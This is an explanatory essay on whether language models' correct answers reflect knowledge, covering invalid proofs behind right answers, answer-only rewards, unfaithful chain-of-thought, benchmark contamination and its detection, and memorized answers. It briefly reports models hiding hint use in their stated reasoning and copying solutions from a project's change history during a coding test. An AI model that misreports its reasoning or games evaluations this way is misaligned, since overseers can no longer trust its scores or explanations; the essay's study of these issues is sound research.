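To study stronger models, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) used human graders to check the proofs that accompanied models' correct final answers to competition problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on final answers, but only 59.5% of o3's correct answers came with a valid proof, a notably lower share than for the other two. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that the human graders were 90.4% accurate, compared with 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it judged the same kind of work.

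*IMProofBench* (2025), whose results include later models, tested the more recent GPT-5.4 on research-level mathematics. The model scored 75% on questions with a checkable final answer but produced a complete solution to only 49% of the proof problems, though the two figures may not cover the same problems. On the 45 questions with both parts, final-answer scores and human grades for the proofs correlated at 0.51, so a correct answer was some evidence of a good proof but far from a guarantee.

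However, a proof can be invalid without containing a false step. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of Olympiad problems, found that two faults, proof by example and solution by trial and error, were especially common when a problem asked for a final answer. A model asked for the largest possible value of some expression might try a few cases and report the largest value it found. Everything it wrote could be true, in which case the solution would satisfy the no-false-lemmas condition. The answer would still be closer to an educated guess than to Smith's deduction, because the few cases don't rule out a larger value.

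Models can reach correct conclusions through false steps when judging proofs, as well as when writing them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models did very well when they only had to say whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

### What a reward for the final answer teaches

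*Brains vs. Bytes* conjectures that the cause is how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In the simplest version, a solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a valid derivation.

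Xu (2025) analyses such ties mathematically in *The Policy Cliff*. When several ways of responding earn equal rewards, a tiny change in the reward can abruptly switch the best policy from one to another. Developers can use this by adding a small bonus for a quality they want. But a small penalty for length could also favour an unsound solution over a sound one just because it was shorter.

Even so, a reward for answers alone can improve the reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Let $s$ be the share of a model's solutions that are sound, and let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that a sound and an unsound solution end in the correct answer. Among the rewarded solutions, the share of sound ones is

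$$s' = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}.$$

Suppose that 40 of 100 solutions are sound, and that 90% of the sound solutions and 30% of the unsound ones reach the correct answer. Training that rewards correct answers then rewards 36 sound solutions and 18 unsound ones, so 67% of the rewarded solutions are sound, compared with 40% of all solutions. On a yes-or-no question, where half of the unsound solutions might succeed, that share would be 55%. Training therefore favours sound reasoning least when answers are easiest to guess, and unsound solutions that succeed get the same reward as sound ones.

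Some evidence suggests that this improvement happens. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after such training. The usual measure, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts gives the right answer. The paper's stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, also requires that the successful attempt contain valid reasoning. On two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model scored higher than the base model on the stricter measure at every K up to 1,024. However, a model with only 8 billion weights judged whether the reasoning was valid. The researchers had it check each solution several times and combined the results in three ways, but repeated checks don't remove errors that the model makes consistently.

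*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposing side. The two positions are compatible, because training may raise the proportion of sound solutions without guaranteeing that any particular one is sound or that the model needed its written steps.

### Correct actions with faulty explanations

The same mismatch can appear when a model acts instead of answering a question. In the main experiment of *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make programs run faster by changing instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code. It had to explain each choice. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements just 41% of the time.

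In one case the model recommended vectorization, which makes a processor handle several numbers at once. It predicted that this would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. The paper argues that this is veritic luck, as in a Gettier case, because the recommendation was correct by accident and not for the reason the model gave.

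The details of the experiment don't fully support this. An explanation counted as wrong if the measurement it mentioned didn't change as predicted, so a correct explanation would have been marked wrong if the effect was too small to detect. The paper also reports an uncertainty of 10 to 15 points in its percentages. In follow-up tests that varied how much of the earlier feedback the model could see, the average success rate never exceeded 33%, so the 72% may not be typical.

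A deeper problem is that the paper attributes the successful actions to genuine rules of thumb that the model learned in training. Programmers recommend vectorization because it often works. If the model chose it for that reason, its success came from a real regularity, much as an experienced mechanic can fix an engine while misdiagnosing the fault. The paper also argues that models lack a proper *basing relation*, the link between a belief or action and the reasons it is based on. But if the model didn't base its action on the explanation, the explanation can't be the false lemma that made the action lucky. Veritic luck depends on how a belief was actually formed, so here it depends on how reliable the rule of thumb is.

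### Did the written steps produce the answer?

This difficulty arises whenever the only evidence of a false step is the model's text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) argues that written reasoning often fails to describe the computation that produced an answer. In one example, a model is finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It may calculate the third side as 16 cm, then add 13 cm to the other two sides without mentioning the change, and reach the correct total of 30 cm. Using 16 would have given 33 cm, so the 16 wasn't a premise of the final answer, and the model must have got the 13 some other way.

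A model's stated reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. When researchers put the answer to a question in the prompt, models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another model said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying digits, but its internal activity showed a different method.

The correct answer for 15% of 80 now looks less like luck. Two errors are unlikely to cancel exactly, but a model that had already arrived at 12, by a sound calculation or from memory, might write 12 after any multiplication it had written. If it also gave 9 for 15% of 60 after writing 60 × 0.2, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The false step would then be an inaccurate account of how the model got its answer, and we couldn't use it to judge whether the answer was lucky.

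The objection also doesn't show that written steps never affect the answer. Barez and colleagues allow that even a mistaken step can help lead the model to its conclusion. One could test this in the van Gogh case by replacing "the Netherlands" with "the United Kingdom" in the model's text and letting it continue. If it then answers "the pound", the written country can determine the answer, and the comparison with Smith becomes much more plausible. If it still answers "the euro", it probably had another route to the answer, perhaps knowledge, a memorized answer or a guess that most famous painters died in countries that now use the euro.

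How the model found its answer doesn't matter for a reader who believes the chain. If she accepts that van Gogh died in the Netherlands and concludes from this that the country where he died now uses the euro, she has inferred a truth from a falsehood, just as Smith did.

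## How test answers enter training data and how this is detected

A model that answers "the euro" regardless of its written steps may have been trained on the question and its answer. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A student who saw the exam in advance may still understand the subject, but the examiner can no longer tell from her mark.

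### How the answers get in

Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the web, and most public test sets are on the web too. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that people have copied CLADDER, a 2023 benchmark of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, into a large and growing number of public repositories. Any of these copies could contaminate a model's training data, so a developer who excludes only the original may achieve little.

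The answers can also enter the training data without the test file. People discuss competition problems on forums and post their solutions. Coding benchmarks often use bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects, so the answer is in the project's later code and sometimes in its release notes. A developer could remove every copy of such a benchmark and still train a model on the answers.

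Paraphrases and translations contain the same question in different words. Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, can also contain test material if the first model worked from test items or had memorized them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suspect a related leak in the model Math-Shepherd. Its developers used synthetic data to train a second model that scored the steps in Math-Shepherd's solutions. Those scores may have revealed the right reasoning for test questions that Math-Shepherd itself had never seen.

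Even publishing test results can leak a test into training data. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before reading its logs of models' answers, to keep bots from collecting them.

### Recalling an answer and recalling a method

One question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

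A model might have memorized "624" as the text that follows this question. If someone changes the letters to 5 pages, it will still answer 624, when the right answer is 1,040. A model that memorized the solution steps instead will get 1,040 by replacing 3 with 5, but it may still fail if the new question adds that James writes no letters during his four weeks of holiday.

Changing a number therefore exposes a memorized answer but not a memorized method. A memorized method is also less clearly a fault, since learning methods from examples is what training is for. Much depends on how many other questions the method can solve. (Whether a memorized answer can count as knowledge is a separate matter.)

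### What each method of detection can show

The most direct method is to search the training data. Developers commonly remove documents that share a long run of words with a test item. Some also compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find close paraphrases. A match shows that the item was in the data, but not that the model learned anything from it. Finding no match is weak evidence that the data is clean, because rewording a question breaks up the runs of words and comparing embeddings is only approximate. Outsiders usually can't search, because most developers keep their training data private.

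Researchers can instead give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it produces the rest word for word. Reproducing a long, unpredictable ending is strong evidence that the model has seen the item. But some endings are easy to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 5 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME when given the first 80% of each, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3, although both models came out before the exam took place. Researchers therefore need to compare the results with those for new questions or other models. A failed completion doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the item, because a model can remember an answer without remembering how the question was worded.

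A third method uses the order of the questions. A researcher computes the probability the model gives to the text of a test file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model wasn't trained on the file, that order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. The comparison works even when the questions are easy to guess, since every version contains the same questions. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also misses questions that entered the training data one at a time or in a different order, and it doesn't show whether the leak raised the score.

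Researchers can measure how much leaked answers raised a model's score by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the results. If the model does worse on the new questions, its old score was probably inflated, unless the new questions are harder than intended. Changing the old questions makes it easier to keep the difficulty constant. Some benchmarks consist of small programs that put new numbers into the questions each time someone runs the test, but Zhang and colleagues note that such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice test catches a model that has memorized "C", but not one that has memorized the words of the correct option.

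Editing mistakes can look like contamination. If a program changes the 3 in James's question to a 5 but leaves 624 in the answer key, it will mark correct answers wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn in *Auditing the Audit* that such details can produce an audit's conclusion without appearing in the reported numbers. They demonstrate five types of failure in their own audit.

### A gap of eight points

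Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 old questions correctly, but only 82% of 1,000 new questions of the same difficulty. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points, so the old score is probably inflated.

The gap doesn't equal the share of questions that the model has memorized. Suppose that it always answers memorized questions correctly, solves 82% of the others, and is no more likely to have memorized hard questions than easy ones. If $r$ is the share of the old questions that it has memorized, then

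$$0.90 = r + (1-r)\times 0.82, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44.$$

The model has memorized 44% of the old test, but its score rose by only 8 points because it could have solved most of those questions anyway. If a stronger model scored 96% on the old questions and 95% on the new ones, the same calculation would give $r = 0.01/0.05 = 20\%$, but a one-point gap could easily be chance. Contamination is therefore harder to detect from scores when a model is already good at the task.

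The two tests also have to use the same settings. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an analysis by Epoch AI in which one model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. That range is nearly as wide as the gap in this example.

### New problems to match GSM8K

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, made this kind of comparison for GSM8K. They had people write a new set of problems, GSM1k, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 original problems, 1,205 remained after this and later checks, which included matching the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

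GSM8K and the new set, GSM1k, seem to be about equally difficult. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, but the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still answered more than half of them correctly, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

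To find out whether memorization explained the gaps, the researchers measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test. For a text of $c$ characters made up of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ (words or pieces of words), they calculated

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Models that gave the test text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The main text gives a Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the models, of 0.36. The abstract instead gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6. A related measure in the same paper, Kendall's τ, is 0.29, which fits the lower figure better.

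On either reading, memorization explains only part of the gaps. Mixtral-8x22b gave the test text the lowest probability of any model, and its instruction-trained version gave it the highest, but their gaps were similar. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. Developers can also inflate a score without using any test questions, for example by collecting training problems that resemble the test or by releasing the version of a model that scores best.

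Contamination can also leave scores almost unchanged. The developers of the Llemma models searched their own training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, but the models did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between the two scores. The company seems unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the largest model had learned to solve such problems whether or not it had seen them. These results are dated, since they cover models from 2024 or earlier, the best of which already scored over 95% on GSM8K.

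### Qwen models and random rewards

Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers. In 2025, several teams reported that the scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems, rose even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same training did little for Llama models and sometimes made them worse.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination, so in *Reasoning or Memorization?* they gave the models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models produced the rest word for word. The table gives the percentages.

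| Problems | Number | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama produced a different question. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B found the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, the figures were 2% and 1%. This is very strong evidence that many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. MinervaMath, which dates from 2022, shows that a test can be public for years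 without a model memorizing it.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether contamination explained the effect of the random rewards. They generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps that Qwen couldn't have seen, and trained the models on the 5-step and 10-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

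They also explain how a random reward can have an effect. The training method limits how far each update can move a token's probability, in their example to within 20% of its old value. Below the lower limit, only updates that raise the probability take effect, and above the upper limit, only updates that lower it do. For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward correction never happens. Random rewards therefore make the model more certain of whatever it was already fairly certain of, which on MATH-500 would include memorized answers.

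Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from contamination rather than from Qwen's mathematical ability, but the evidence that contamination occurred is much stronger than the evidence that it explains most of the gains. The same mechanism would also strengthen a sound method that Qwen already used with confidence, and an earlier study had suggested that random rewards brought out existing habits such as reasoning in code. Long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, so new problems in the style of MATH-500 would make a fairer comparison. Part of the gain may not have been an improvement at all, because the base model did much worse when its prompt used the standard chat format, and training largely restored the score it achieved without that format.

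Unlike Llama, Qwen learned from correct rewards to do the new arithmetic better than the best of 16 attempts before training, so it wasn't relying only on memory.

### New questions with old patterns

Generating new problems prevents a model from recalling the exact question, but the new problems can all share the same patterns. CLADDER fills templates with new variables and probabilities. Many of its questions give the probability of an outcome without an action, then with it, and ask whether the action makes the outcome more likely. A model can usually answer by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". It can ignore the description of what causes what, which the question is supposed to test.

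Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLADDER questions. A simple classifier that used only surface features of the text answered 87% of them correctly on average, about as many as current language models. They also trained four open language models that had probably seen little or nothing of CLADDER. These models scored between 52% and 64% before training, over 80% after 2,000 examples and over 94% after 16,000. Models that did well on CLADDER did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another source.

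The researchers then deleted the causal background from the questions, so that formal reasoning could no longer settle the answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies in their training data, but they couldn't inspect the data to confirm this. A capable model that had never seen CLADDER could also sensibly guess by comparing the two remaining probabilities, so the experiment is better evidence that the models used a shortcut than of how they learned it.

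### Memorized bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. For more than a year, developers regularly reported scores on it when they released new models.

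OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The auditors gave GPT-5 the description, tests and original fix for each task, and GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the audited model to reveal what it remembered. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. For some tasks, all three audited models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Given only a task number, Gemini produced the correct change to a rule for checking usernames, including the line number.

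Such memories can help a model pass the tests. In one task from Django, a tool for building websites, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

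The audit shows that contamination exists, but not how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added. The models may have learned the fixes from the projects' own code and release notes rather than from copies of the benchmark. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* reports that leading models, given only a description of a bug, named the faulty file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified tasks, but at most 53% of the time for projects outside the benchmark. This gap suggests memorization, though the models may just know the benchmark's projects better because they are more popular.

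Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, as part of a series of benchmark reviews that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives no reasons for the rating and doesn't discuss training data, so the rating isn't independent evidence of contamination.

### Faulty tasks are a separate problem

OpenAI's auditors also found tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. They examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks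 number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, though the auditors didn't review the other 362.

Contamination raises scores, while faults like these lower them for a model that hasn't seen the answers. The two can combine, as in a task that asks for a tool to read Python's type labels. Its hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who solves the problem but names the function something else will fail, while a model that remembers the original fix will use the right name and pass, even if it is a worse programmer.

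When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, a review assisted by AI agents found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and five software developers found faults in 249. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. Other tests were so shallow that incomplete solutions passed, which can raise scores.

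Someone has to examine the tasks themselves to find such faults, because neither a search of the training data nor a completion test would find them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) present a system of AI agents that examines each task in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish the audit results, the checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

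A model can also find the answer while taking the test. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from a project's record of past changes. This differs from contamination because the model may not have seen the answer in training. To prevent such copying on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all changes made after the date of the bug report from each project's record.

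## Whether a memorized correct answer is known

Suppose a pupil memorizes the answer key for a mathematics exam. Question 7 is how many pencils there are in six boxes of seven, and the key lists 42. In the exam she writes "42" without multiplying. Her teacher can't judge her arithmetic from this, but the pupil may still know the answer.

### What the pupil knows

A student might know that the answer is 42, why it is 42, or how to solve problems of this kind, and she can know one of these without the others.

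She probably knows that the answer is 42. A teacher worked it out and checked it, and she relies on the teacher's work as people rely on an encyclopedia for the date of a battle. Her belief couldn't easily have been false, so it isn't true by luck. If she had picked up last year's key by mistake, and last year's question 7 happened to have the same answer, she would be right by luck, as Alice was when she read the stopped clock. She would also be right by luck, like Henry, if she had bought the real key from a website where nineteen of the twenty keys on sale were fakes.

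The key contains only final answers, so she has no belief about why the answer is 42. Her not knowing why is therefore not a Gettier case, which would require her to have a belief about the explanation that was true by luck.

She also doesn't know how to solve such problems, since she couldn't answer a question about six boxes of eight. But memorizing many answers can lead to a method. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on logic puzzles with final answers but no reasoning steps. The models memorized many of the puzzles, and their reasoning improved as they memorized more.

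### Forgotten sources and remembered guesses

Anna and Ben are both sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and neither remembers how they came to think so. Anna read it in a good atlas. Ben guessed it in a quiz when he was eight and never found out whether he was right.

Anna seems to know, since otherwise people would lose most of their general knowledge as they forgot where they had learned it. Ben doesn't know, because his memory preserved a guess and added no evidence for it. On the day of the quiz he was right by luck and had no justification, like Dylan with the jack of hearts. He has since forgotten that he was guessing, and a firm memory is normally a good reason to believe something. If it justifies his belief here, forgetting has turned a lucky guess into a Gettier case.

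Anna and Ben would answer questions the same way, and they differ only in how their beliefs began. This matters for models because training adjusts the weights without recording which text was responsible. A correct answer from memory might have begun like Anna's belief or like Ben's, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

### Three kinds of memorized answer

A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia was trained on many texts that state this fact, and people who could check it wrote and corrected many of them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls the resulting link to the facts *derivative answerability*: past corrections can shape the model's output through the texts, but new facts can't affect it after training ends. If any belief a model holds from memory is knowledge, this one is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves the term "memorization"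 for near-exact recall that survives only small changes of wording, so it wouldn't call the answer memorized if the model gives it however the question is worded.

The number of texts that give an answer matters less than whether anyone checked them independently. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants. A model could be trained on one annotator's careless error dozens of times.

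An answer that the model saw once, in an answer key, is closer to the pupil's case, and whether it counts as known depends on how reliable the key is. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers among 1,000 GSM8K problems, so a model that recited that key would be right about 99% of the time. The key to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, is less reliable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions it reviewed closely. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which offers a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

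A reliabilist could therefore say that an answer recited from GSM8K is justified and one recited from the chemistry questions is not. But unlike the pupil, a model doesn't choose the good answer key. Training fits it to a sound key and to a muddled forum post in the same way. If we judge the method by everything the model memorized from a single reading, even the GSM8K answer seems less well justified.

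The last kind is a string recalled without any grasp of the question. A model that outputs "624" after any text that begins roughly like the GSM8K problem about James's letters has no belief about how many pages he writes, so luck isn't why it lacks knowledge. Suppose someone changes the question so that James writes 2 pages to each of three friends instead of 3 pages to each of two. The answer is still 624, so the model is still right. If we do credit the model with a justified belief, this is like reading the right time from a stopped clock, because the edit broke the link between the memorized answer and the question, and the answer is correct only by coincidence.

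It is hard to show that a model lacks any grasp of a question. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that produced the right answer and a full explanation from just a few keywords of a problem, and also tried to answer an invalid input. This is good evidence of recall, but recall doesn't rule out understanding. A mathematician who understands the Königsberg bridge problem very well can also give the answer after hearing only "Königsberg" and "seven bridges".

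### What happens when the key is wrong

A pupil who memorized the answer key and a pupil who multiplies will give the same answers wherever the key is right, so the most direct way to tell them apart is to look at questions where it is wrong. If a misprint gives 46 as the total for six boxes of seven pencils, the pupil who memorized the key will write 46 and the pupil who multiplies will write 42.

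With a model, we also have to allow for natural mistakes. The person who wrote the key may have made an error that anyone might make, so a model that never saw the key could give the same wrong answer. Let $q$ be the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the model gives the key's answer, $r$ the share on which it recites the key, and $e$ the chance that it makes the same mistake when it isn't reciting. Then

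$$q = r + (1-r)\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{q-e}{1-e}.$$

Suppose a model repeats 30% of the wrong answers in a test's answer key, while similar models from before the test was published give 5% of them. The model is then reciting on about 26% of these questions. Recall is easier to distinguish from skill here than on questions where the key is right, because a skilled model that wasn't reciting would usually disagree with a wrong key.

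Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, created this situation deliberately. They trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. In 5% of the sums, they replaced the correct answer with a random number that differed from it in every digit, so no natural mistake would lead to it. For example, the training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By the end of training, the model reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and also solved nearly all of the new sums it was tested on.

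The model still had the ability to do the sums it got wrong. Earlier in training, it had given the correct first digit for nearly all of them, although it had never seen the correct answers. Even after it had memorized the wrong answers, the researchers could read the correct first digit from its third layer about half the time, and the memorized digit only about 10% of the time. In the fourth and final layer, the memorized digit almost always replaced the correct one.

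In a second task, a model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in training. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model became much worse at reciting memorized names, even though reciting a name doesn't require knowing who the mentor is. Recall seems to have used the same mechanisms as reasoning, at least in these very small models.

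No one appears to have published a count of how often large commercial models repeat the errors in published answer keys. The closest results suggest they often don't. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. After the researchers corrected the labels of 211 test items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. It had therefore disagreed with the old key on at least 190 of the 211, and it couldn't have memorized the new labels because they didn't exist when it was trained.

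This is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers found the errors. A panel of models went through 4,917 items, and people reviewed only those where the models' answers conflicted most with the key. If all the models had memorized a wrong label, their answers would have matched it, and nobody would have reviewed the item. *KisMATH* has the same problem, since it found the 11 GSM8K errors by checking where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key. So does *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which found two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam by reviewing the questions where at most one model's answer matched the key. In a fair version of the test, people would look for errors without help from models.

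Some evidence does point to recitation, though not of wrong answers. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 solved one task with the help of a setting it remembered, `edit_only`. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites work by Deng and colleagues in which commercial models could guess wrong options that researchers had hidden in multiple-choice questions. Understanding a question helps very little with guessing the exact wording of a wrong option.

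A model that fails the wrong-key test might still know the answers it memorized from the correct part of the key. Someone who trusts a good encyclopedia will repeat its misprints, but we don't conclude that she learns nothing from it. The test shows whether an answer came from the key or from the question. If it came from the key, we still have to ask how reliable the key is.

### "One big Gettier case"

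Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman (2024), two philosophers at the University of Tennessee, argue much more broadly in a guest article for VentureBeat that true output from a chatbot is "one big Gettier case". A language model extends patterns in text, and in their view this process has nothing to do with whether the result is true or justified. They compare its users to Dharmottara's travellers. The chatbot's statement is like the mirage, and the evidence for it, which probably exists somewhere in the training data, is like the water under the rock. That evidence "played no role" in producing the output. They add that if a user asks for reasons, the model only produces text that resembles a justification.

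Kallay and Gehrman conclude that a fake justification is no justification at all. But a true belief without any justification is a lucky guess like Dylan's, not a Gettier case, which leaves part of the comparison unclear. The comparison works better for the user, and they do apply it to her. She may have good grounds for trusting the chatbot, such as its record on questions she could check.

The best reply is that memorization causally connects the answer to the training text. The travellers would have seen the same mirage if the water under the rock had been a mile away, but the model would answer "Sydney" if every text in its training data had named Sydney as the capital of Australia. Du and colleagues demonstrated this dependence on a small scale by changing the answers in the training data, and the model's answers changed accordingly. When the texts are accurate because people checked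 them, the answer is also causally connected to the fact itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds another causal connection, through the program that checks the answers.

Kallay and Gehrman could answer that only the *statement* about Canberra shaped the output, while the evidence for it, such as Australian law, did not. That may be so, but Anna also relied only on a statement when she read the atlas. If the model lacks knowledge for this reason, then people also don't know most of what they learn from one another.

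Their claim holds for some outputs. Reynolds gives the example of a statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the statement comes from a calibrated instrument, errors in it can be detected. A text-only model may produce the same sentence because numbers like that are common in such reports, so if it is true, that is luck. The same applies to an invented citation that happens to match a real paper, and to a memorized fact that was true during training, became false and later became true again. Users often can't distinguish these from well-supported answers. If lucky and invented answers are common enough on some topic, a user who receives a well-supported one is like Henry in front of the real barn. If Henry doesn't know that he is seeing a barn, the user doesn't know the answer either.

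### Generated text treated as an observation

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, make a narrower argument about agents, programs that let a language model use tools and act on the results. One tool might look up a patient's temperature in a database, and another might be a second language model that suggests a diagnosis. Common agent software records both results as observations, so a tentative diagnosis of pneumonia can gain the same standing as a measured temperature. Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering* and describe it as the Gettier problem built into software.

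They present a theorem that such software can't avoid circular justification, but one of its assumptions is that the software accepts every tool's result as an observation, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. They report no experiments. They propose labeling each tool by whether it observes the world, computes something from observations or generates text, and no longer counting generated text as observed.

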